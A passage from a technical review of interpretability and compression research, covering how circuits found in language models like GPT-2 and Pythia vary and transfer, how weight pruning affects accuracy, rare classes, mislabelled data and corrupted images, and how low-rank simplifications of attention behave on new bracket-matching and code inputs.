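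Ablating the primary heads cannot show whether the backup heads help the network generalise, because it changes the network instead of the input. A more direct test would keep the primary heads, remove the backups, and measure accuracy on many new kinds of prompt.

### Many circuits with the same accuracy

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that perform the same task but share as few connections as possible. They learned a mask over GPT-2's connections, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. They set every discarded connection to zero instead of substituting average or corrupted activations, which could have helped the circuit perform the task.

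On the indirect-object task, one circuit had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, out of about 32,500. Both always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. That is still about twice the 46 or so that two random sets of these sizes would share.

The searches found different circuits even without the penalty. In 20 searches that differed only in their random starting points, the circuits averaged 99.95% accuracy, and only 20 connections appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues also found different circuits with ACDC when they changed the order in which it tested the heads within a layer, and with attribution patching when they changed only the names in the prompts.

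They explain this with an argument about sums. If many connections each add a little to the right name's score, many different subsets can add enough. Suppose ten connections each add 1 and a score of 5 is enough for the right answer. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and each gives a circuit that works and has no unnecessary parts. Some pairs of these circuits share no connections.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a similar earlier study, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, in which Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions and listed every circuit that reproduced a network's outputs without error. They usually found several circuits, each with several valid interpretations, and the number grew quickly with network size. In separate work, Méloux and colleagues found that the scores gradient-based methods assign to connections vary widely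 between inputs. The circuit from a single run is therefore better understood as one sample from a range of possible results.

The criterion for success also affects how many circuits qualify. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning several times with each of two objectives. When the circuit only had to favour the right name, 644 connections appeared in at least one run and 35 appeared in every run. When it had to match the network's probabilities for every possible next word, 787 appeared in at least one run and 226 in every run. They think the stricter objective makes the method look more stable by keeping connections unrelated to the task. The greater overlap could also arise because the stricter objective rules out circuits that reach the right answer in a different way from the network.

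Their smallest circuit, which has three connections and chooses the right name 86.7% of the time, is a likely example of this. Information passes from the input to the first feed-forward layer, then to head 7 of layer 10, and then to the output. Wang and colleagues had identified that head as a negative name mover, which normally attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's score. In the three-connection circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it probably attends equally to every word. It would then lower the score for "John" twice and the score for "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a method that the full network does not use.

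When Chen and colleagues removed any one of these three connections from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. These results fit neither of the simple arrangements above. If the connections were in parallel, the one left after removing two would keep accuracy high, and if they were in series, removing just one would lower it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active while the model runs normally. Their masks, like Ahuja and colleagues', are weak evidence of this, because they show only how each circuit performs with the rest of the model switched off.

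### Different circuits, or samples of one mechanism?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also finds that circuits for a single task can differ greatly, but it attributes the differences mostly to noise from the search. In the copying task it studied, a prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and the model has to supply the sixth. The study ran ACDC on four sets of prompts, ranging from fairly rare to very common words, and on a mixture of all four. Three runs on each of the five sets, in each of five Pythia models, gave 75 circuits.

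In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three runs on words of the same frequency. But a circuit from one run did about as well on another run's test prompts as on its own. When several connections could do the same job, small differences between the prompts seem to have determined which ones ACDC kept, as in the parallel example.

Even connections that ACDC had selected for only one set of prompts helped about as much on the other sets. In Pythia-1.4b, adding them to the connections common to all five sets raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the prompts they were selected for and by 73 points on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections selected for at least three of the five sets alone recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

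Chen and colleagues' circuits may also share a core. When they kept only 11 connections common to the circuits, accuracy was still above 90%. They argue that even this core is dispensable, because their search could find circuits without its three most important connections if it handled the two possible orders of the names separately. When one circuit had to handle both orders without those three connections, average accuracy fell to 52.3%.

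Even if the frequency bands share one mechanism, a circuit that ACDC finds on one band can leave out connections that others need. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones, but circuits from common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The full model scored at least 92.9% on every band. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes the difference to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. In a smaller experiment on matching verbs to their subjects, the difference ran the other way in four of the five models.

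A coarse test that keeps all the outgoing connections of every selected component can hide such losses, because it restores many connections that the search had discarded. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised the apparent accuracy of the core common to all five sets by 85 percentage points.

Rai and colleagues found more failures to transfer between their variants of a single task. Of 21 pairs of indirect-object variants, circuits transferred in both directions for three pairs, in one direction for 14, and in neither direction for four. They counted any loss of faithfulness beyond the estimated noise as a failure, so the failures include modest losses. By contrast, circuits for completing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions for all nine pairs.

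The overlap between two circuits poorly predicted whether they would transfer. The median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred in both directions, 55% for pairs that transferred in only one, and 45% for pairs that transferred in neither.

A circuit can also combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and extracted a single circuit from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. A circuit extracted from addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, worse than the fully ablated model. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, and 55% only in the box circuit. So a circuit can score well on the mixed inputs used to find it even when the network doesn't handle them all in the same way.

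*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani and colleagues, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about the indirect-object circuit. It tested GPT-2 small on altered prompts, including some that the algorithm attributed to the circuit should get wrong. The circuit still worked surprisingly well, using all of its original components with some extra input connections. This is compatible with the failures Rai and colleagues found, because a circuit defined by its connections can fail on a new prompt variant even if the network still uses the same heads. Franco and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that a name-mover head can also keep its general role while the signals it uses change with the prompt template.

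### A behaviour spread over many heads

Ablating a single head can also have almost no effect even when no head is a backup. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* studied language models that learn labels from examples in the prompt. The prompt might label complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", then give a new sentence for the model to label. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers record each example sentence's category at the position of its label. About ninety "reader" heads in later layers then find the labels whose category matches the new sentence and copy them. Another 24 heads, which the study calls "brakes", work against the most recent label.

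Removing any single reader lowered the right label's advantage in log-probability by at most 0.09 nats. Removing twenty readers lowered it by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The study's explanation is that no head added more than 0.2 nats directly, so an advantage of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Each head does a small part of the job, whereas in the parallel example either component could do all of it.

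The study tested whether the twenty reader heads differ only in strength, in which case a few amplified heads could replace the rest. Removing 17 of them raised the loss by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. The study then multiplied the output of the remaining three by four. This reduced the increase only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying by eight made it worse. The study concludes that the other heads carry information that these three lack.

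A small circuit was therefore not enough. With 79 of the model's 1,152 heads working normally at the final position, the model kept about 60% of its advantage for the right label. With 189, it did better than the full model. On one kind of invented label, the advantage rose from 0.55 nats to about 1.44, partly because the heads left out included more that work against the right label. By Wang and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, this increase is a large error, even though it favours the right answer. The test left every head working at earlier positions, where the model records the examples, so it covers only the last part of the process.

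The study found the original circuit using prompts with arbitrary labels. When the labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food", the circuit kept only about a quarter of the advantage that came from the examples in Qwen, and a little under half in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen, the study found 110 more heads that mattered for these prompts, and including them restored nearly all of that advantage. With arbitrary labels, these heads attended in much the same way but barely affected the answer. The study suggests that more heads can copy a familiar word than an arbitrary label.

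This is good evidence that components with almost no effect on the discovery set can matter on other inputs. The study changed only the prompts, so the heads were not backups for damaged parts. The smaller circuit does worse on meaningful labels, which makes it a flawed explanation of the model.

### A search that found no compact backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for backup components in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* and found none. They studied how four language models choose between a person and a thing to complete a sentence. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing, such as a storm.

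The smallest circuit that EAP-IG found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7 and 13% in the other models. Ablating only the 20 connections that EAP-IG ranked highest lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in every model. No other set of 20 tested lowered it below 0.58.

Punzo and colleagues then removed each circuit and repeated the search on what remained. No replacement circuit had a faithfulness above 0.0005. When they removed only the top 20 connections, the best replacement reached 0.056. The models apparently had no second compact circuit that this method could find. The researchers acknowledge that a backup could be spread over many more connections, or appear only with other data or another objective.

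A bottleneck in series could also explain the result. The connection from the input to the first feed-forward layer ranked among the most important. If later routes all depend on that layer, removing the connection would disable all of them, even those that run in parallel. But the first layer is not a bottleneck for every task. When Chen and colleagues removed the same connection from GPT-2, accuracy on the indirect-object task was still 99.9%.

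Punzo and colleagues also tested the original circuits on new inputs. They changed the sentences, the possible answers (from common nouns to names), or both. The table gives the accuracy of each circuit, with the full model's accuracy in brackets.

| Model | New sentences | New answers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
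| Gemma 3 4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

When only the sentences were new, two circuits did slightly better than the full models. When the answers changed as well, every circuit did much worse than its full model. The parts outside the circuits therefore helped the full models on these inputs, although the search had found no backup components among them on the original task.

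## What weight pruning does to accuracy, rare cases and shifted inputs

Engineers have tested compressed networks on rare classes, corrupted images and mislabelled data, which circuit studies seldom do. But the engineers usually retrain the remaining weights, which makes it harder to tell what the deleted ones contributed.

### Pruning and retraining in rounds

The standard method is iterative magnitude pruning, which assumes that the weights closest to zero matter least. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, used a version with four steps:

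1. Train the network to completion.
2. Remove a fixed share of the remaining weights, starting with the smallest.
3. Reset the learning rate to its value from early in training.
4. Train the remaining weights again, and repeat until few enough are left.

Each round kept 80% of the remaining weights, so n rounds left 0.8ⁿ of the original weights, or about 11% after ten rounds and 0.9% after 21. A network pruned for 21 rounds had trained for roughly twenty times as long as an ordinary one.

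In another version, step 3 also resets the surviving weights to their values at or near the start of training. This version comes from the "lottery ticket hypothesis", which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019. According to the summary in *Sparse Double Descent* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2022), the hypothesis is that a large network contains a subnetwork, called a "winning ticket", that trains well from its original starting weights but much worse from new random ones.

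The lottery ticket hypothesis is about which networks can learn a task. It does not imply that the large network, once trained, relies only on the winning ticket. The ticket is trained on its own after the other weights are removed, so it may end up with different weights and a different method from the large network's.

### How much of the gain comes from extra training

Pruned networks often do slightly better on new data than the networks they came from. The traditional explanation is that a network with fewer weights is less able to overfit. Jin and colleagues tested this by running the whole pruning schedule, including its extra rounds of training, without removing any weights.

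They compared the two procedures on VGG-16, an image classifier, using the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Pruned networks that kept more than 1% of their weights were indistinguishable in accuracy on new images from the full network given the same training. They found the same pattern on four other combinations of network and dataset. The improvement over an ordinary network therefore came from the longer training.

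Jin and colleagues also tried the reverse, making networks smaller without training them for longer. They built a series of networks, each 80% as wide as the one before. On four of the five datasets and architectures, the best of these did worse than the best pruned network.

The extra training mainly helped with the examples that influence learning most. Jin and colleagues identified these by measuring how far the network's predictions were from the right answer early in training. When they pruned to the level with the best accuracy, the average change in training loss on the fifth of examples with the largest early errors was 3.5 to 71 times as large as on the rest, depending on the dataset and network.

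The VGG-16 result gives some support to both views of the discarded parts. Nearly all the weights were unnecessary for classifying new images of the same kind as the training images, but removing them did not improve accuracy. They were unnecessary only in the sense that further training could adjust the remaining weights to compensate.

### Training data with wrong labels

Removing weights does help when many of the training labels are wrong. Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment after mislabelling a random share of the training images. On CIFAR-10, pruning VGG-16 to the best level improved its generalisation by 5.2% with 15% of the labels wrong, 16.1% with 30% wrong and 34.6% with 60% wrong.

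This time, longer training was not enough, as the full network with the extra rounds did worse than the pruned one in nine of 13 combinations of network, dataset and noise level. Making the network narrower worked almost as well as pruning, with a test error at most 2.1 percentage points higher. The benefit seems to come from having fewer weights, however they are removed.

The training losses suggest why. The unpruned VGG-16 fitted the wrong labels nearly as closely as the right ones, with a loss only 0.03 to 0.13 higher. In the pruned networks, the loss on the wrong labels was 1.38 to 2.97 higher. The pruned networks no longer had the capacity to memorise the wrong labels, but they could still learn the patterns shared by the correctly labelled images.

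This is good evidence that spare capacity can hold harmful memorised material. But the largest gains came from data in which more than half of the labels were wrong. On the standard datasets, which contain far fewer errors, the unpruned network did as well as the pruned one.

### Pruning that makes overfitting worse

With wrong labels in the training data, pruning can also lower accuracy before it raises it. He, Xie and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with 20%, 40% or 80% wrong labels, and removed a fifth of the remaining weights in each round. They divide the results into four phases:

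- In the "light" phase, the network still has many more weights than it needs, and its accuracy barely changes.
- In the "critical" phase, it still fits the training data, wrong labels included, but its accuracy on new images falls.
- In the "sweet" phase, usually with more than 90% of the weights gone, it can no longer fit all the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new images rises, often well above the original.
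- In the "collapsed" phase, too few weights remain to learn the task at all.

They call this pattern "sparse double descent", because it resembles the rise and fall in error that other researchers see when they change a network's width. The critical phase comes when the network has barely enough weights to fit its training data. This phase appeared whether the program removed the smallest weights, used gradients to choose which weights to remove, or removed weights at random. It came earlier in pruning when more of the labels were wrong, since memorising wrong labels takes more weights.

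Jin and colleagues' measurements suggest a further cause. When they pruned a network called ResNet-20, the first rounds slightly lowered the loss on wrongly labelled examples. The network still had room to memorise them, and each round gave it more time to do so.

He, Xie and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how far a network's final weights are from its starting weights. On handwritten digits, this distance was greatest at about the sparsity where accuracy was worst. The distance had no such clear peak on CIFAR, and the researchers leave their explanation as a hypothesis.

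One experiment restored the deleted weights in pruned networks, setting them to zero, and continued training at a low learning rate. Networks from the sweet phase soon overfitted severely, because they could now memorise the wrong labels in their training data, which pruning had prevented.

At some levels of sparsity, networks that restarted from new random weights did better than winning tickets, which restarted from their original weights. Both followed the same four phases, but the randomly restarted networks reached the sweet phase with fewer weights removed.

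He, Xie and colleagues did not see the dip in accuracy when they left all the labels unchanged. The dip also nearly disappeared when they recorded each network's best accuracy during training instead of its accuracy at the end, so stopping earlier would avoid most of the harm.

### Which classes and images change

A network's average accuracy can stay level while it gets better at some things and worse at others. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) examined this in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, using ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 ResNet-50 networks at each level of pruning, removing weights gradually during training.

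| Weights removed | None | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.68% | 76.46% | 75.87% | 75.02% | 72.60% |
| Classes with a significant shift | – | 68 | 170 | 372 | 637 |
| Images with a different majority answer | – | 1,819 | 2,193 | 3,073 | 5,136 |

Hooker and colleagues found the shifted classes by subtracting each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on each class, then testing whether pruning changed the difference. A class could therefore count as shifted because its accuracy fell less than the overall accuracy did. But the losses were larger than the gains, so pruning concentrated the damage in some classes.

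The significance threshold was 5%, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass it by chance even if pruning had no effect. The 68 classes that passed at 30% sparsity are weak evidence of an effect, but the 637 at 90% are strong evidence.

The last row counts what Hooker and colleagues call "pruning-identified exemplars", or PIEs. An image is a PIE if the most common answer among the 30 unpruned networks differs from the most common answer among the 30 pruned ones. The definition doesn't involve the correct label, so the pruned networks may be right and the unpruned ones wrong.

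Some images would probably count as PIEs without any pruning. Hooker and colleagues also tested networks with weights stored in 16 bits instead of 32. Accuracy fell by only 0.03 points, but the majority answer still changed on 2,019 images. If two groups of 30 networks are each almost evenly divided about an image, chance can easily give them different majorities. A few thousand of the 5,136 PIEs at 90% sparsity may be borderline images of this kind.

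The PIEs were certainly hard. An unpruned network classified only 39.8% of those found at 90% sparsity correctly, compared with 81.2% of the other images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images without telling them which were PIEs:

| | PIEs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong, or too little in the image to support it | 20% | 9% |
| Several objects in the image | 59% | 40% |
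| Label hard to tell from similar ones | 44% | 9% |
| Blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted | 14% | 14% |

A pruned network that changes its answer on an image with more than one plausible label has not necessarily lost a useful ability. The image might show both a canoe and a paddle, or a crab that could belong to either of two similar classes. Hooker and colleagues conclude that unpruned networks use most of their capacity for unusual examples, and suggest that cleaning the data might be a better way to handle some of them. The survey supports the suggestion about cleaning more directly than the claim about capacity use, which they did not measure.

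### Corrupted and unusual photographs

Hooker and colleagues then tested the same kind of network on shifted inputs from ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with artificial blur, noise, fog and other corruptions. Removing 90% of the weights reduced accuracy on images with impulse noise (random black and white specks) from 42.2% to 25.3%, a relative loss of 40%. The smallest relative losses, for changes such as brightness, were between 7% and 8%.

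These relative figures make the damage look more widespread than it was. The same amount of pruning lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points on uncorrupted photographs, and by 4.0 to 6.0 points for nine of the 12 corruptions in the detailed results. For the other three, the three kinds of random noise, accuracy fell by 12.6 to 16.9 points. Pruning made the networks much more sensitive to noise, but only slightly more sensitive to blur, fog or distortion.

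ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because networks tend to get them wrong. Pruning reduced accuracy on it from 0.89% to 0.36%. That is a relative loss of 60%, but a drop of only about 40 correct answers, from 67 to 27. The unpruned network could hardly do the task, so this test provides little evidence about what pruning removed.

### Compressed networks that became more robust

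Other researchers have found that pruning makes networks more robust. Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, compared six compression methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption. They used five networks of different designs and sizes and removed 50% to 95% of the weights.

Two traditional methods made the networks less robust, especially at high sparsity. One prunes a trained network once and then trains it a little more. The other prunes gradually during training, as Hooker and colleagues did. The two studies therefore agree about gradual pruning, although they used different datasets.

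By contrast, iterative pruning with rewinding moderately improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, whether it reset only the learning rate or the weights as well. The largest gains in robustness came from two methods that never train the weights. They search a network of random weights for a subset of weights that classifies images well. The resulting networks were sometimes slightly less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images but clearly more accurate on corrupted ones.

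Diffenderfer and colleagues also added patterns of a single spatial frequency to the images, from broad bands to fine stripes. With 80% of the weights removed, the traditional methods raised the error rate by up to 10 percentage points on some patterns. The methods that search among random weights lowered it by up to 50 points on some patterns.

Diffenderfer and colleagues conclude that compression harms robustness only if engineers use an unsuitable method or start with too small a network. Two results suggest that the starting size matters. They report that Liebenwein and colleagues had earlier found that the small ResNet-20 lost accuracy on CIFAR-10-C when pruned, using methods that included one from the paper that introduced learning-rate rewinding. In Diffenderfer and colleagues' own tests, the random-weight methods coped better with heavy pruning when the starting network was larger.

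Longer training is another possible cause of the gain in robustness. A network pruned in rounds trains for much longer than an ordinary one, and Jin and colleagues found that longer training alone matched the benefits of pruning on clean CIFAR-10 images. If the same is true of corrupted images, some of the gain does not come from removing weights. Longer training would not explain why methods that leave the weights untrained work, and Diffenderfer and colleagues say they do not know why only certain methods do.

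In one of their headline results, a large classifier with 96% of its weights removed scored 91.24% on CIFAR-10-C, over two points more than a well-known unpruned classifier trained with the same altered images. The two networks had different architectures, so the comparison shows only that a heavily pruned network can be robust. The tests of each network against its own unpruned version are better evidence that pruning helped.

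Blur and noise are also a limited kind of shift, because they obscure the cues that usually identify a frog without making those cues misleading. Neither of these image studies tested a shift like the one in HANS, where the usual cue points to the wrong answer and BERT's subnetworks failed.

### Rare diseases in medical images

In medicine, rare cases may matter most. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026), Khalid, Saleem and colleagues studied a set of chest X-rays with 20 labels and a set of skin photographs with eight. The most common X-ray label, "no finding", had 44,625 training images, while the rarest condition, air trapped in the middle of the chest, had 88.

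Khalid and colleagues pruned two architectures by four methods, up to 95% sparsity. For magnitude pruning and random pruning, they removed weights from a finished network without retraining it. For SNIP and GraSP, they used gradients to choose which weights to remove from a network trained on ordinary photographs, then trained the remaining weights on the medical images.

With all four pruning methods, performance tended to fall earlier and further on rare conditions than on common ones. Holste and colleagues had named this "long-tail forgetting" in 2023, after studying a single method. Since all four methods showed it, it is unlikely to result from one particular rule for choosing weights. Some individual conditions were exceptions, and SNIP sometimes improved performance slightly at low or moderate sparsity.

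Part of the trend could be noise. One condition had only 55 test images, and scores from so few images vary a lot, so a rare condition can reach the study's 20% loss threshold partly by chance. But the study also measured the size of the loss at 95% sparsity, and rare conditions lost more there too.

Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network learns many overlapping ways to recognise a common disease but only a few ways to recognise a rare one, so pruning would be more likely to remove something essential to the rare disease. They did not test this by counting those ways. A simpler possible explanation is that a weight that matters only for a rare disease contributes little to the average loss, so pruning may remove it, just as averaging leads circuit discovery to discard rarely needed components. This could apply to SNIP, which ranks weights by their effect on the training loss, but not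 to random pruning, which ignores the loss.

SNIP preserved performance best overall. This may be because its networks were trained after pruning and the magnitude-pruned ones were not, rather than because SNIP chooses better weights.

The study also compared heatmaps that mark which parts of an image most affected the network's answer. Random pruning changed the heatmaps even at low sparsity, while magnitude pruning changed them abruptly at high sparsity. After magnitude pruning to 95% sparsity, at least 99% of the gradients used to make the heatmaps were close to zero, although many of the network's neurons were still active. Unlike accuracy, heatmap quality did not depend consistently on how common the disease was. Even for a common disease, a heatmap from a heavily pruned network may therefore be a poor guide to which parts of the image affected the original network's answer.

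### Language models that can choose but not write

He, Sun and colleagues, who found that pruned language models often fail when they have to write, measured the effect in Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. They removed eight of its attention layers or eight of its feed-forward layers:

| | Full model | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
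| Multiple choice (average of five tests) | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Written answers (average of five tests) | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| School maths problems, one of the written tests | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

They blame the step that turns scores into probabilities, and its formula shows how it can magnify a small change. If words i and j have scores zᵢ and zⱼ, then at the standard setting

pᵢ / pⱼ = e^(zᵢ − zⱼ)

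The ratio depends only on the difference between the scores. Suppose the model is choosing between two words with scores of 20 and 19, and pruning changes these to 19.4 and 19.6. The cosine similarity between the old and new scores is 0.9995, where 1 means that the two lists of numbers are in exactly the same proportions. But the probability of the first word falls from 73% to 45%, and the cosine similarity between the old and new probabilities is only 0.86.

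A small change in the scores often leaves the same option ahead in a multiple-choice test, but errors in a written answer build up from word to word. If pruning gave each word a 1% chance of sending the answer off course, a 200-word answer would stay on course 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰).

The collapse can be sudden. He, Sun and colleagues asked another model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, how many hair clips a girl sold in two months. The model still gave the right working and answer after they removed four layers of either kind, but with eight removed it produced strings of digits or repeated the same few words.

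Their measurements fit this explanation, but they pruned one layer at a time and left the rest of the model intact. Removing eight layers together could also cause larger changes inside the model, especially since the small-change approximation they use fails for the first and last layers.

### A circuit in place, with its effect reversed

Pruning can also disable a circuit without removing any of its listed parts. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2 small in 12 ways and examined the 26 heads of its indirect-object circuit after each. They removed either attention heads or feed-forward neurons, chosen by the size of their weights or at random, and did not retrain the model.

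Removing half of the heads by size deleted the heads that write the answer, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 45.7%, close to guessing between the two names. Removing 30% of the feed-forward neurons by size left all 26 heads in place, but accuracy fell to 17.7% because the model usually ranked the wrong name higher.

The name-mover heads still copied names after the neurons were removed. In the intact model, they added 3.58 to the right name's advantage over the wrong one, but without the neurons they subtracted 1.10. One of these heads gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the name it should have copied. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the missing neurons had supplied the information these heads need to find the right name.

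With 70% of the neurons removed, accuracy rose to 42.2%, but only because the heads had lost so much information that they no longer strongly favoured either name.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka warn that ordinary tests can miss a reversal of this kind. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, is lower for better models. It was 74.6 for the model with the reversed circuit and 140.1 for a model that had lost 30% of its heads at random, even though the second model did better on the name task. But the intact model's perplexity was 11.5, so both models were clearly damaged. The reversal was also clear from the accuracy of 17.7% on a choice between two names, since guessing would give about 50%.

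The study used one small model and one random seed. It describes removing the neurons with the smallest weights but explains the result as if it had removed those with the largest, so it is unclear which were removed. If it removed those with the smallest weights, the circuit depends on neurons that magnitude pruning treats as the least important. The damage is less surprising if it removed those with the largest.

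On either reading, a list of 26 heads doesn't fully explain how GPT-2 small does this task. The model can keep all of those heads and still give the wrong answer, because what they do depends on information from neurons that the list leaves out. The result was even more pronounced on a second task, in which the model had to complete a year with a later one. Removing 30% of the neurons by size lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing 30% of the heads by size left it at 66.1%.

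### What carries over to masks without retraining

The gains that Jin and colleagues measured required retraining, either because the network trained for longer or because it relearned the task with less room to memorise. Masking a finished network involves no retraining, so their finding that VGG-16 can work with little more than 1% of its weights is no reason to expect a circuit of that size, cut from a finished network, to do well on new inputs.

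The experiments without retraining are the closest matches to masking. These were magnitude and random pruning in the medical study and all 12 versions of GPT-2, and they mostly showed losses. But they removed weights by size or at random, whereas a circuit search tests what each component does for a particular behaviour. A well-chosen mask should do less damage on the inputs it was made for, and researchers have also chosen masks specifically to remove spurious cues.

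Masking individual weights can also go wrong in a way that ordinary pruning does not, because the mask can make a network perform a task that it never learned. Diffenderfer and colleagues' random-weight methods produced accurate image classifiers just by choosing which untrained weights to keep. Ahuja and colleagues' searches, which could only keep or drop each of 48 whole attention heads, failed on random networks, probably because they had far fewer choices. The smaller the parts that a search can remove, the more important it is to run the same search on an untrained network.

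Hooker and colleagues' results apply less directly to minimal circuits and sparse features than they may seem to. They trained their pruned and unpruned networks separately, so the pruned networks were not parts of the unpruned ones. When the two groups classify an image differently, the cause could be any difference in how they learned, so the result doesn't show what a particular set of weights did in the original network.

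Hooker and colleagues' method would be more informative if researchers applied it to circuits. A circuit and its network share weights, so any difference between their answers to the same input must come from what the mask switched off. Finding the inputs where they differ requires a large and varied collection of prompts, but no correct labels. People could then sort these inputs, as Hooker and colleagues' volunteers did, into ambiguous cases where either answer is reasonable and cases where the network had used the discarded components to get the answer right.

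## Low-rank and sparse-feature replacements

Circuit discovery and pruning switch off components or weights. Researchers can instead leave every component in place and simplify the activations that pass between them. They keep only the directions in which the activations vary most, or the part that a few features can describe, and run the network on the result. As with circuits, they usually judge the replacement by how well it works on familiar inputs.

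### Matching brackets with four dimensions

Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten levels deep. A closing bracket has to match the latest bracket that is still open. For example, the only closing bracket that can follow "( [ ] { }" is ")".

Each layer had one attention head. The first head helps to work out how deeply nested each position is. The second finds the latest opening bracket at the current depth, which is the one to close. It does this by comparing lists of 32 numbers, a "query" for the current position and a "key" for each position it might attend to. The score for a position is

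q · k = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + q₃₂k₃₂

and a higher score gives that position a larger share of the head's attention.

Friedman and colleagues collected the second head's keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and simplified them in two ways. The first used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the keys and queries vary most, and kept only a few of those directions. The second used clustering to sort the keys and queries into groups, and replaced each one with the centre of the nearest group.

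With only four directions, the simplified model agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions when the pattern of opening and closing brackets was familiar from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often gave a different answer. Clustering produced the same kind of gap. Length might have explained the difference, since the strings with familiar patterns had at most 30 brackets, so Friedman and colleagues separately tested new patterns of up to 32 brackets. Agreement was still lower than on familiar patterns.

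The original model was about 75% accurate on strings nested more than ten deep. A simplified version with eight directions made mistakes similar to the original's at depths seen in training, but did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original mostly succeeded.

The discarded directions seem to have held precise information about depth. One of the strongest directions in the keys and queries encodes whether the depth is odd or even. When the simplified models attended to the wrong bracket, that bracket was usually an even number of positions from the correct one. They had kept the odd-or-even information but lost the detail that distinguishes, say, depth 4 from depth 6.

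Friedman and colleagues suggest two reasons why a simplification might lose such details. The sample of training strings may not contain the inputs that need them, in which case a more varied sample could help. Or the details may be present in the sample but account for so little of its variation that the method drops them. A more varied sample might not fix this second problem.

### One-hot attention at greater depth

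Friedman and colleagues simplified a model without using a sample of data. An attention head normally spreads its attention over many positions, but they used one-hot attention, which gives all of it to the position with the highest score. The resulting model closely matched the original on familiar and new patterns within the usual nesting depth, and slightly outperformed it on deeper nesting.

The gain on deeper nesting came mostly at the greatest depths, and in cases where the original already gave the right bracket its highest score but also attended to other brackets. If the right bracket gets 40% of the attention and several brackets of another type share the remaining 60%, the head's output may favour the wrong type, even though the right bracket got the largest single share. One-hot attention prevents this by putting all the attention on the highest-scoring bracket.

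In this case, the discarded part made the original model perform worse on new inputs. But someone who relied on the simplified model would miss why the original makes errors, because the simplification removes the stray attention that causes them.

The two results are compatible. One-hot attention suits this task, which requires attending to exactly one earlier bracket. Reducing the keys and queries makes that bracket harder to identify.

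### Code completion

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment on transformers that predict the next character of a computer program. The models had four layers with four attention heads each and were trained on Java functions with at most three levels of nested brackets. The researchers tested them on new Java functions, more deeply nested Java functions, and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go.

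They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the model's prediction stayed the same. They counted only characters that the original model had predicted correctly, so every disagreement was a mistake by the simplified model. Agreement was lower on the unfamiliar languages than on Java, and the difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification.

No gap was visible on deeper Java functions. Friedman and colleagues suggest that human-written code contains other clues to the right bracket, so the model relies less on precise attention than it does with random strings.

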